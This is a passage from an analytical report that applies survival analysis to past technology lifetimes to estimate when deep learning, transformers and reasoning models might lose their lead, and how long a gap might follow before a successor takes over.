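These methods also had far fewer resources than deep learning has. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (Hannun, 2021) attributes a decade of progress in speech recognition to exponential growth in computing power and data. Hannun observed that by 2021 only the best-funded industry laboratories could afford some of the leading research. The number of researchers has grown too. *The Pulse of AI Research* covers about 106,000 papers from the 15 months to March 2026, over six times as many as Hao found in 25 years. However, it draws on four sections of the same database, while Hao used only one.

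More resources can't always overcome a method's limits. Larger collections of speech didn't overcome those of the HMM after 2004, and methods that relied on hand-designed features didn't improve much with more computing power. Deep networks can improve much more. Smith and colleagues, for example, found that the error of their networks kept falling in a regular way as they increased the computing power used for training more than 200-fold. Deep learning may therefore last longer than its predecessors if laboratories can keep adding resources, but its progress may stall quickly if they can't.

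Based on this class, about 20 years is a reasonable time scale for deep learning. It lies between the shortest subfield lifetimes and the 30 years or more of symbolic AI, and it is close to the mean length of Andersen's patent curves, which come from entirely different data. For transformers, the lifetimes of single designs support the estimate of about ten years from computing hardware, CDs and downloads. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates are based on few independent observations.

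Reasoning models have one fairly close precedent in "discriminative" training, which adjusts an existing model to separate correct transcriptions from incorrect ones. Speech researchers got much of their progress from it in the decade before 2010. By 2010, Wegmann and Gillick thought its gains were running out, but Saon and colleagues still used a form of it in 2015 to train the neural networks that had replaced Gaussian mixtures. Training models to reason could likewise stop producing rapid gains within a decade and still remain in use after the transformer is replaced.

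## Turning a set of lifetimes into a probability

A time scale of about 20 years for deep learning isn't yet a forecast. The quickest way to get one is to assume a constant hazard of one in 20 per year, which gives a 22% chance that the era ends within five years. But that figure would be the same if deep learning were two years old or fifty, and it ignores how widely past lifetimes vary. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, takes account of both. For technical eras, the procedure is:

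1. List past cases, using one definition of the start and one kind of ending.
2. Keep the cases that are still running, with the age each has reached.
3. Estimate the survival function, $S(t)$, from the whole list.
4. Divide by $S(a)$, where $a$ is the present era's age, to get its chance of lasting longer.
5. Repeat under other reasonable assumptions and report the range.

### Estimating survival from eight cases

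The Kaplan–Meier method estimates a survival function without assuming anything about its shape. It splits time at each ending, estimates the chance of getting past that point, and multiplies the chances together. If $d_i$ cases end at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ cases were still running just before, then

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \leq t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

*Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that a censored case counts in $n_i$ for as long as it has been observed, then drops out of the count without lowering the curve.

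The eight cases below come from computing hardware and earlier AI methods. Each lifetime is the number of years a technology led before another displaced it. Several dates are rough. For example, statistical translation led for somewhere between 16 and 26 years, and the table uses the midpoint.

| Years in the lead | Case | Still running just before | Chance of getting past this point | $S(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
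| 5 | Relays | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 8 | Separate transistors | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 8, censored | Convolutional networks | 6 | no ending | 75% |
| 10 | Hand-designed features | 5 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 14 | Vacuum tubes | 4 | 3/4 | 45% |
| 21 | Statistical translation | 3 | 2/3 | 30% |
| 22 | HMMs with Gaussian mixtures | 2 | 1/2 | 15% |
| 55, censored | Integrated circuits | 1 | no ending | 15% |

Deep learning has led for 14.2 years. 45% of cases last longer than that, and 15% last beyond 24.2 years, so its chance of losing the lead within ten years is 1 − 0.15/0.45, or 67%. The same calculation gives a five-year chance of zero, because no case on the list ended between the ages of 14.2 and 19.2. But that result depends on how the cases are dated. If statistical translation led for 16 years instead of 21, the five-year chance would be 33%.

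Eight cases are too few for the method to work well. Dudley, Wickham and Coombs (2016), in *An Introduction to Survival Statistics*, relay the advice to stop drawing a small study's curve once fewer than ten patients remain, and this list starts with only eight cases. The curve is also most uncertain at its right-hand end, where deep learning is.

A forecaster can get a steadier answer by assuming a constant hazard and dividing the number of endings by the total years observed. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) describes this ratio for events that can recur, such as infections, but it also works for events that happen only once. Here, 6 endings in 143 years give a rate of 4.2% per year, which implies a 19% chance of an end within five years. With only six endings, the 95% interval for that chance runs from 7% to 37%. Deep learning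 caused three of the six endings within a few years, and if those three amount to one independent ending, the interval widens to about 6% to 42%.

The list should also include deep learning itself, since its 14.2 years without an ending are evidence about the hazard. Adding it lowers the estimate from 19% to 17%. One survivor makes a visible difference here because the list has only six endings. Ord points out that one more survivor would hardly change a forecast based on a human life table, which combines millions of deaths.

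Kaplan–Meier and the constant-hazard estimate both assume that a case's censoring is unrelated to how soon it will end. Integrated circuits meet this condition, since their observation stops in 2026 only because that is the present. Convolutional networks may not, because their observation stops just when vision transformers were catching up with them. If convolutional networks are counted as having lost the lead at eight years, the constant-hazard estimate rises from 19% to 22%.

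### Why some lists run short and others run long

Long lifetimes are the most likely to be still running when someone compiles a list, so dropping the unfinished, or censored, cases removes mostly long ones. Alligon and colleagues showed this with 1,000 simulated lifetimes whose true median was 25 years, about 31% of them censored. Kaplan–Meier estimated the median at 25.1 years, while dropping the censored cases gave 22.1. The effect on the eight technologies is larger because integrated circuits account for so many of the observed years. Without the two censored cases, there are six endings in 80 years, and the deep learning era's chance of ending within five years rises from 19% to 31%.

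Histories of technology tend to cover finished cases. Mercure (2013), in *An age structured demographic theory of technological change*, observes that researchers can reliably measure a transition's time scale only after the transition has happened. The technologies most like deep learning are recent and still growing, so they are the hardest to include.

Relying on famous technologies biases the estimate the other way, because a technology that led for three years leaves less trace than one that led for sixty and may never come to a forecaster's mind. The same bias affected a study of actors, which found that Academy Award winners lived almost four years longer than their less successful peers. Winners had to live long enough to win, whereas the study included other actors no matter how young they died. A reanalysis found no significant difference.

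Statisticians call a sample length-biased if the chance of choosing a case is proportional to its duration. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* defines the term for studies of patients who are already ill. When the hazard is constant, the mean lifetime in a length-biased sample is twice the true mean, so a class of technologies that averages 20 years would seem to average 40.

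If a forecaster adds cathode ray tubes to the list because everyone remembers them, they contribute 67 years and one ending, which lowers deep learning's estimated chance of ending within five years from 19% to 15%. A fairer method counts a case only from the age at which it could have entered the list. If cathode ray tubes would have come to mind only after 50 years of use, they should contribute 17 years and one ending, and the estimate rises to about 20%. It is better still to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, such as including every method that ever held the top score on a given benchmark.

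### An example with two classes

Deep learning may belong with long-lived approaches such as integrated circuits or with short-lived ones such as relays, and a single average lifetime doesn't account for this difference. To allow for both, a forecaster can assume that eras come in two classes, each with a constant hazard, with mean lifetimes of 10 and 40 years. Before considering deep learning's age, the forecaster treats it as equally likely to belong to either class.

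The chance of reaching 14.2 years is $e^{-14.2/10}$, or 24%, in the ten-year class, and $e^{-14.2/40}$, or 70%, in the forty-year class. Deep learning did reach that age, so the forecaster multiplies each prior weight by the matching chance and rescales:

$$w_{10} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.24}{0.5 \times 0.24 + 0.5 \times 0.70} \approx 0.26$$

The forty-year class gets the other 74%. An era in the ten-year class has a 39% chance of ending in any five-year period, and one in the forty-year class has a 12% chance. The forecast is the weighted average:

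$$0.26 \times 0.39 + 0.74 \times 0.12 \approx 0.19$$

The same steps give the other entries in this table, which shows the chance of an end within five years.

| Era | Age | Prior weights 80/20 toward the ten-year class | Equal weights | 20/80 toward the forty-year class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 14.2 years | 28% | 19% | 14% |
| Transformers | 9.5 years | 30% | 21% | 15% |
| Reasoning models | 2.2 years | 33% | 24% | 17% |

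The prior weights matter more than the ages. Switching between the two sets of weights changes the probability by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 5 for moving from the youngest era to the oldest. The earlier evidence helps somewhat in choosing the weights. A 20-year mean for deep learning implies putting two-thirds of the weight on the ten-year class, which gives 23%. For transformers, the time scale of about ten years favors putting 80% or more of the weight on the shorter-lived class, so 30% is a better estimate than 21%.

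The result for reasoning models is far below the 69% from the age-only rule because the forecast assumes that neither class has a hazard above 10% per year. If the forecaster adds a third class with a mean of three years, which is how long music downloads led their market, and weights all three equally, the chance for reasoning models rises from 24% to 37%. Deep learning stays at 19%, because almost nothing in the three-year class would have lasted 14.2 years. The choice of whether to include short-lived classes therefore matters most for young eras, since an old era is very unlikely to belong to one.

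Although each class has a constant hazard, the combined hazard falls with age. It starts at 6.3% per year, is 4.4% at deep learning's age, and approaches 2.5%. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) shows that the combined rate of any two such classes declines toward the lower of their two rates. According to *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007), the statistician Frank Proschan found that failures on each of several airplanes were consistent with a constant rate, but the pooled data showed a falling rate because some planes had more failures than others. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) warns that a fleet of hard drives that mixes reliable and unreliable models appears to fail more often when new, even if no individual drive does.

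Proschan could separate the explanations because each plane failed many times. Deep learning can lose its lead only once, so we can't tell from its survival whether it has become harder to displace or was a long-lived approach from the start. The forecast is the same either way, as long as the classes are right.

### Overdue or misclassified

Under a constant hazard, the same class can include very short and very long lifetimes. If lifetimes in the short class instead cluster tightly around ten years, then deep learning, which has lasted 14.2 years, either belongs to that class and is overdue to end, or never belonged to it.

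The Weibull distribution can represent either loose or tight clustering. Its survival function is

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\eta)^k}$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale and $k$ the shape. When $k$ is below 1, the hazard falls with age. When $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant, and when $k$ is above 1, it rises. A higher $k$ also packs the lifetimes closer together. The next table keeps the mean of the short class at ten years, varies $k$, and leaves the forty-year class unchanged. The "spread" is the standard deviation of lifetimes in the short class.

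| $k$ | Spread | Deep learning, equal weights | Deep learning, 80/20 | Deep learning, certainly in the short class | Transformers, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 19% | 28% | 39% | 21% |
| 2 | 5.2 years | 26% | 45% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 3.6 years | 25% | 47% | 95% | 39% |
| 5 | 2.3 years | 15% | 22% | nearly 100% | 49% |

Moderate clustering makes deep learning look overdue and raises its chance of ending within five years, but tight clustering brings that chance back down. At $k = 5$, only 2.3% of the short class would reach 14.2 years, compared with 70% of the long class. Survival to that age is then 30-to-1 evidence for the long class, and equal prior weights become 3% for the short class and 97% for the long. A forecaster would need to have started out 97% sure that deep learning belonged to the short class to give it even odds of belonging there now.

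The values in the last column increase from top to bottom because transformers are 9.5 years old, almost exactly the typical lifetime in the short class. Their survival so far doesn't rule out their belonging to that class. A strict ten-year rhythm is therefore a much greater threat to transformers than to deep learning.

The combined hazard shows the same thing. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) writes the hazard of a mixed population as the average of its classes' hazards, weighted by how many members of each class have survived. With $k = 5$, that average rises from about 2% per year at age 5 to 17% at age 11, then falls to 7% by age 14.2. The hazard within the short class is still climbing steeply at that age, but so few of its members are left that it barely affects the average.

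Caves's dogs clearly belong to a species with a known lifespan, so we can tell that a 12-year-old one is near the end of its life. It is less clear which class a technical approach belongs to. The argument that deep learning is overdue to end therefore needs strong independent reasons to put it in a class whose members reliably end at about ten years.

We don't have those reasons so far. A single Weibull curve fitted to the eight technologies has $k$ of about 1.2, which is close to a constant hazard, and gives deep learning a 21% chance of losing the lead within five years. Eight cases are too few to estimate $k$ precisely, and mixing different classes of technology would hide any clustering of lifetimes within each class. But the lifetimes range from 5 years to over 55, which doesn't support the idea that technologies lose the lead on a strict schedule.

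Rising hazards do occur elsewhere. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) fitted Weibull curves to how long facts in Wikipedia articles and simulated medical records stayed current before a new value replaced them, treating facts that were still current as censored. The value of $k$ was below 1 in every group but one, so older facts were generally less likely to change. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors became more likely to replace the longer a patient had been on them. Whether the hazard rises or falls with age therefore depends on what is being studied, and a forecaster has to learn it from similar cases.

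### Counting research effort instead of years

Years may be the wrong unit if an era ends because of the work people put into finding something better. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted growth in researcher-years, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power.

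The two classes allow a rough version of this check. Davidson, writing in 2021, assumed from recent data that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% per year. Research and development in the United States had grown by an average of 4% per year over 80 years. If every 1% increase in research effort brings an era closer to its end by the same amount, and effort on past technologies grew by 4% per year, then one year of AI research counts as 2.75 ordinary years. Deep learning's effective age is then 39 years, and the next five years count as almost 14. The chance that the era ends within those five years rises from 19% to 31%.

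The increase is less than proportional because surviving 39 effective years is also much stronger evidence for the long class. If growth in the number of researchers slowed to 4% from now on, the chance would be only 13%.

There is a good argument for measuring in years. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that advances usually get harder to find as a field matures, but the field also gains researchers. The two effects roughly cancel, so the time between advances stays about constant. However, the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so the effects may not cancel here, and the 31% figure is worth including in the range.

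### Assuming that lifetimes have shortened

Kaplan–Meier treats a case from 1940 and one from 2010 as equally informative. Dudley and colleagues suggest checking this assumption by splitting the sample into early and late entrants. The four hardware cases, which started earlier, had three endings in 82 combined years, or 3.7% per year. The four AI methods had three in 61, or 4.9% per year. These rates imply a 17% and a 22% chance of ending within five years. With only three endings in each group, the difference could easily be luck, or it could reflect the difference between hardware and software. Comparing only the finished cases would suggest that the AI methods lasted longer, since those cases averaged about 18 years in AI and 9 in hardware.

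Andersen's patent curves didn't get shorter over a century either, so there is no strong case for a large adjustment. Cutting both class means by a quarter, to 7.5 and 30 years, raises the chance of the deep learning era ending within five years to 22%, from 19%. Halving them, to 5 and 20 years, raises it to 26%. The chance less than doubles because deep learning would already have lasted almost three times the short class's mean, and so would very probably belong to the long class.

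### Choosing the range to report

Davidson published a central estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% from other inputs he found plausible. The equivalent estimate that deep learning will be displaced by the end of 2031 is about 20%, with a range of roughly 10% to 35%. This range excludes the higher figures in the Weibull table because they depend on considerable confidence in a ten-year rhythm, which the list of lifetimes doesn't support.

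For transformers, about 30% is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 15% to 50%. The top of the range is higher because transformers are at the age where a ten-year rhythm would matter most. For reasoning models, the examples run from 17% to 37%, depending on the prior weights and on whether the forecaster allows a class of very short eras. Reasoning models have survived for 2.2 years, which does little to settle either choice, so a single central estimate would be more precise than the evidence supports.

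### Common errors

Most mistakes in this kind of forecast leave a recognizable mark on the result.

- Forgetting to condition on present age. The forecast includes the chance of endings that would already have happened. With two equally weighted classes, 62% of eras end before age 19.2, so a forecaster who skips this step gives deep learning a 62% chance of ending by 2031 instead of 19%.
- Dropping the cases that are still running. The survival curve falls to zero at the longest finished lifetime, as if no approach could lead for more than 22 years.
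- Treating running cases as if they ended today. Several endings appear on the date when someone compiled the list. For the eight technologies, this raises the five-year chance to 24%.
- Choosing cases from memory. The list contains hardly any lifetimes under ten years, and the forecast is too reassuring.
- Taking the steps of a Kaplan–Meier curve literally. The forecast shows no danger for several years and then a sudden jump.
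- Counting survival twice. On a random date, 80% of the eras in progress would belong to the forty-year class, because those eras last four times as long. If a forecaster starts from those weights and then also adjusts for deep learning's age, the answer is 14% instead of 19%. Caves shows that the prior should describe eras at their start, and that age should enter only once.
- Treating one kind of ending as censoring for another. An approach that has lost its lead can no longer run out of improvements while leading, so it shouldn't stay among the candidates for exhaustion. The chances of the separate endings then add up to more than 100%. In a study of transplant patients that Alligon and colleagues cite, treating deaths as censored put the five-year chance of relapse at 51.5%, when the correct figure was 31.6%.
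- Counting overlapping cases as independent. The central estimate may look sensible, but the interval around it is too narrow. Listing phrase-based translation next to statistical translation, for example, adds an ending without adding much information.

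## Estimating the gap before a successor takes over

An early end to the deep learning era would slow AI progress only if deep learning stalled before a successor was ready. The gap is the time from the stall until the successor restores progress.

A simple model shows what the length of the gap depends on. Suppose the best systems gain one point per year until the old approach stops improving. At that moment the successor is $d$ points behind and gains $v$ points per year. The record then stands still for

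$$\text{gap} = \frac{d}{v}$$

years. If $v$ is above 1, the successor gets back to the old trend line after $d/(v-1)$ years. With $d = 3$ and $v = 3$, the record stands still for one year and is back on trend six months later. With $v = 1$, it stands still for three years and then stays three years behind for good. If the successor has already caught up when the old approach stops, there is no gap, and a chart of the best results may barely bend.

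On Sennrich's chart of Edinburgh's machine translation systems, neural translation improved so fast between 2015 and 2016 that it needed only about seven months to pass the best statistical score. Even if statistical translation had stopped improving in 2015, the field would have lost less than a year of progress.

### Three intervals and their dates in AI

The gap is easy to confuse with the time from an approach's invention to its dominance, or with the time from one dominant approach to the next. Both can last decades even when the gap is zero, because the old approach may keep improving until its successor takes over.

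Neural networks are the standard example of a slow rise. Scott Alexander's list of landmarks on Astral Codex Ten dates the first ones to the 1950s and the multilayer perceptron to 1967. Interest fell sharply after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what single-layer networks couldn't compute. It revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a multilayer network contributes to the error. A neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012, so the rise took 26 years from the revival, or more than 50 from the first networks. AI still progressed in the meantime, as symbolic methods and then other kinds of machine learning improved.

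The transformer became dominant much faster. Alexander counts five years from its invention to ChatGPT, its first big commercial success. But the paper that introduced the transformer already reported record results in translation, so its rise took either five years or no time, depending on what counts as dominance.

| Successor | Invention to dominance | Exhaustion to recovery | Time since the previous approach took over |
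|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks in speech, 2012 | 26 years from 1986 | 6 to 8 years | About 22 years |
| Deep networks for locating objects, 2013 | 27 years from 1986 | About 3 years | About 10 years |
| Neural translation, 2016 | 30 years from 1986 | None | 16 to 26 years |
| Transformers in translation, 2017 | Under a year | None visible | About 1 year |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2.6 years from chain-of-thought prompting | At most 18 months | 4 or 5 years from the start of language model scaling |

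Only the middle column measures the gap. For speech recognition, the gap runs from 2004, when error rates stopped falling, to between 2010 and 2012. For object detection, it runs from 2010 to late 2013. In translation, recurrent networks beat statistical systems and were replaced by transformers so soon afterward that progress hardly had time to stall.

The gap before reasoning models arrived was at most about 18 months. Until 2024, laboratories made most of their progress by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and the reasoning model o1-preview 18 months later, so the gap would be a year and a half if pretraining had stalled right after GPT-4. The true figure is probably smaller, because models kept improving in between. The idea was also available early, since researchers at Google had described chain-of-thought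 prompting in January 2022.

The times between dominant approaches don't show how long the gap before a successor will be, because a field can change approaches every two years and stall each time, or every thirty years and never stall. The intervals between Alexander's landmarks since 2010 are seven, five and two years, but this acceleration may come from when the list was written. A list written in 2026 naturally includes smaller advances from the last few years than from earlier decades. Someone writing it in 2050 might drop two of these, and the acceleration would disappear.

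### What happened to the airspeed record

The airspeed record includes one gap that closed and another that is still open. The official record rose by about 5.5% per year from 1923 to 1931, but by only 1.9% per year from then until April 1939, when a German propeller plane reached 755 km/h. Propeller planes were running out of room to improve, but the first jet plane flew just four months later. A British jet set the next official record, 976 km/h, in November 1945, and the record rose by 6.5% per year for the next 20 years.

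The length of the first gap, between propeller planes and jets, depends on how we measure it. Six and a half years passed between the last propeller speed record and the first jet record, but war had stopped official record-setting, and a German rocket plane secretly passed 1,000 km/h in 1941. If we count from 1931, when improvement slowed, the gap is about 14 years. Forecasters will have the same trouble measuring an AI gap, because returns usually fade before they stop.

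The second gap has lasted 50 years. An American jet reached 3,331 km/h in 1965, and the SR-71 raised the record by only 6% in 1976. No crewed jet has beaten it since. NASA showed in 2004 that a faster engine was possible, when its X-43A, a small uncrewed scramjet aircraft, flew at about 10,900 km/h. That fits Alexander's explanation on Astral Codex Ten that nobody would pay for the next step.

A working successor may still not restore progress if nobody wants the improvement enough to pay for it. AI companies have a stronger motive to pay, but investors fund AI partly because they expect rapid progress. A stall of several years could therefore reduce funding for finding a successor just when researchers needed it.

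### Alexander's argument for a few months

Alexander's estimate of a few months assumes that once scaling stalled, every lab would start trying the neglected proposals at the same time, and that one of those proposals would soon work.

He also explains why the next approach should prove valuable in less than the five years the transformer took. Most of that time went into scaling up, which has already happened. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to commit to it can give it enough computing power for a model the size of a human brain.

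Deep networks for speech recognition had to wait for faster computers. A successor to today's methods might not have to, in which case the gap before it takes over could be shorter than the six to eight years seen in speech recognition.

The estimate of a few months depends on how good the proposals are. Suppose the laboratories can together test ten proposals at a serious scale every four months, and they keep testing new ones until one works.

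| Chance that a proposal works | Relationship between the ten proposals | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Independent | 6 months |
| 10% | All ten succeed or fail together | 3.3 years |
| 1% | Independent | 3.5 years |

The first row fits Alexander's forecast. But if most proposals are variations on one idea, or each is unlikely to work, the same effort takes years. A proposal might also fail its first test because it needs different data or training tricks that nobody has worked out yet, whereas transformers have had nine years of such refinement.

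Laboratories may also be unable to add a new idea to the models they already have. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten debated this for continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release. One, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that a model has to be trained that way from the start. If so, a laboratory would have to train its first competitive successor from scratch. Another replied that the obstacle is more practical than technical, because laboratories replace their models every few months and have little use for one that learns slowly in between. In that case, a stall in progress would remove their reason for neglecting continual learning.

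### Whether success uses up the supply of ideas

The table shows how much depends on proposals differing from one another. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) argues that breakthroughs reduce that variety. It analyzes 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 and 73,089 peer reviews from 45 conferences and workshops.

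The researchers took the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and measured how unevenly attention was spread across them each year. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. It stayed flat through the arrival of the Web and of deep learning, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Over the same years, AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55%. Authors changed their main subject between AI, systems and theory 918,862 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

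Evaluating unfamiliar work may have become harder too. Reviewers' average confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences now struggle to match papers with experts. Several conferences now make prolific authors review more papers. When Lu and colleagues simulated this policy with 100 scientists, the accepted papers shifted toward those authors' tastes. They present this as an illustration of how the policy could backfire, not as a prediction.

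The claim that ideas run out faster with each breakthrough is based on a count of nouns. A noun counts as an established idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that standard. The number of living ideas rose after each breakthrough, then fell below the ceiling implied by an S-curve. The shortfall was modest after the 2012 ImageNet result and severe after the transformer, and the number has already begun to decline in the large language model period. The researchers report a similar cycle in structural biology.

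This part of the evidence is weak. The paper fits a curve with six adjustable parameters separately to each period, and 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly data points, so the curve would fit almost any path well. The data also come from a December 2025 snapshot, which would have missed some of that year's papers, so part of the latest decline could be an artifact of incomplete data. The paper itself says the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

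Nouns are also a rough stand-in for ideas. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can develop new methods using familiar words, and that much industrial research never appears in papers. The transformer also arrived during a boom in funding and computing power, so the data can't isolate its effect on what people study.

More basically, none of these measures estimates the time until a successor takes over. Attention can narrow even as more people explore alternatives. If a field grows sixfold and the share working on rivals to the leading approach falls by half, three times as many people are working on rivals. Lu and colleagues note that neural networks survived for decades as a minority program. A successor may likewise need only a small group that keeps working on it.

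A successor also may not need a wide mix of ideas. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) argues that major breakthroughs often come from close work on established ideas, citing Alan Turing's theory of computation and the scale-free model of networks, in which a few points have most of the connections. Although two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, they weaken the inference that the next breakthrough will take longer because attention has narrowed. The narrowing since 2017 is a reason to doubt that ten existing proposals amount to ten independent chances at a successor, but it doesn't justify adding a particular number of years to the gap.

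### Hardware built for the old approach

Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher, gives another reason to expect delay. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, she argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her examples included neural networks, which were held back for decades partly because ordinary processors ran them badly. They advanced quickly once researchers could use graphics chips designed for video games.

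The computing power is already in place only for a successor that runs well on the chips in existing data centers that were designed for transformers. A successor that needs a different kind of chip would be delayed while companies designed and manufactured it and wrote the software, and few would start before the approach had worked at scale.

Laboratories in a hurry would first try the proposals that suit their existing chips. Hardware might then have more effect on which successor wins than on how long the field waits for one. Hardware would lengthen the gap a lot only if all the good candidates needed new chips.

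Hooker now thinks the leading approach is close to its limits. She told Fortune (2026) that most laboratories won't quadruple the size of their models each year, "mainly because we're seeing saturation in the architecture." She has a commercial interest in this view because she runs Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million to build models that learn as they work.

### Who is paying for a successor in 2026

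Investors are now funding several companies that want to replace part of the current approach.

The largest sum went to Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It builds world models, which learn to predict how a physical scene will change. LeCun considers large language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In September 2026 an AMI executive described the company as being in a "research and building phase" and wouldn't discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

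Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026, founded Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is working on learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on designs that would scale better than transformers. Tworek also wants to automate the company's own research. Its first $100 million reportedly included money from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. Axios (2026) found in a regulatory filing that by August the company was seeking up to $500 million more.

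| Company | Reported funding | What it wants to change | Would success end the deep learning era? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | Replace language models with world models | Probably not |
| Odyssey | €267 million | Simulate the physical world | Probably not |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Learn from far less data, perhaps without gradient descent | Possibly |
| Core Automation | $100 million, seeking up to $500 million more | New learning algorithms and a replacement for the transformer | Possibly |
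| Adaption Labs | $50 million | Models that adapt cheaply as they work | Probably not |

Flapping Airplanes has the most radical aim, which is to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains nearly every deep network. Doing so would come close to ending deep learning as people now practice it. The company estimates that humans learn from 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than current models, according to The Decoder.

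Chip companies are paying for some of this work. Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD backed Odyssey, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). World Labs (2026), another world-model company, announced in September that it had agreed to join AMD, partly to get "closer to the hardware." If a new approach needs different chips, close ties between its developers and a chipmaker could shorten the wait.

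The largest laboratories are also looking for alternatives. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026), where he leads research on model architecture (eWeek, *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*). This counts somewhat against Alexander's view that leading laboratories won't pursue new paradigms while scaling works. However, architecture research may just as well produce a better transformer. Shazeer also helped develop mixtures of experts, which developers incorporated into transformers.

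Some researchers are also moving away from language models. The Associated Press article *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who began to feel he was reaching a dead end in his eighth year of studying them. One case doesn't offset the large flow into AI that Lu and colleagues measured, but their categories count a move from language models to world models as staying within AI, so a revival of alternatives inside the field might not show up in their migration figures.

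These efforts make it less likely that laboratories would begin a search with only untested papers. But the five companies in the table have raised only about $1.7 billion, less than 1% of the hundreds of billions going into AI infrastructure. Funding also shows only what investors believe, and none of these companies has shown a general-purpose system that rivals the leading language models. Several are aiming at robotics and simulation. For a forecast of self-accelerating research, a world model that transforms robotics would close the gap only if it also restored progress in coding, mathematics and running experiments.

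### How long a gap to expect

The gap should be longer when a more fundamental layer of the technology stops producing gains. If training models to reason stops producing them, laboratories can keep the same network and improve pretraining and other training methods. If the transformer stops improving, they need a new architecture but can keep the chips, the data and most of the software. If deep learning as a whole stops improving, much of the hardware, data and software may be useless, and the candidates to replace deep learning are less developed than the alternatives to the transformer.

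The next table gives rough chances for gaps of three lengths, assuming that deep learning stops yielding progress before a successor has caught up. The short gap matches Alexander's forecast. The middle one is about as long as the stall in locating objects, and the long one represents a search for a successor that finds nothing for many years or loses its funding, as happened with airspeed. The chances are judgments because the historical cases are too few and too different to calculate them.

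| Approach that runs out | About 6 months | About 3 years | About 15 years | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to reason | 75% | 20% | 5% | 1.7 years |
| Transformers | 50% | 40% | 10% | 3.0 years |
| Deep learning | 20% | 50% | 30% | 6.1 years |

For transformers, this estimate gives a 50% chance that the gap will be as short as Alexander expects. But the 10% chance of a very long gap accounts for half of the three-year mean, and for deep learning the long gap accounts for almost three-quarters of the mean. A forecaster who considers only the most likely length will therefore underestimate how much delay an early end could cause.

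AI systems that do research could lower all of these estimates. Even if deep learning stops improving, the systems it has already produced will keep working, and laboratories can run more of them as chips get cheaper. These systems could test many more proposals per month than people can. That helps most when good proposals already exist and laboratories lack the time to try them. It helps less if the missing step is an idea that current systems can't come up with, or if each test needs a training run that takes months no matter who designs it.

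## Checking the estimate against evidence on current returns

Past lifetimes are most useful to a forecaster who doesn't understand an approach well enough to see where it will stop. Scott Alexander gives an epidemic as a contrasting example on Astral Codex Ten. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can forecast when the outbreak will slow, and has little use for the average length of past outbreaks.

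Direct evidence of this kind should outweigh past lifetimes when it identifies both a limit and a date. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, so a 1930s engineer who knew this and how fast the airspeed record was rising could estimate when propeller planes would stop getting much faster. Most of the evidence about AI identifies only a limit or only a date. Human writing is finite, but that alone is consistent with deep learning stalling in 2028 or in 2048. A bend in a fitted curve gives a date, but if nobody knows what causes the bend, the next data point can change that date.

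### A curve fitted to METR's task lengths

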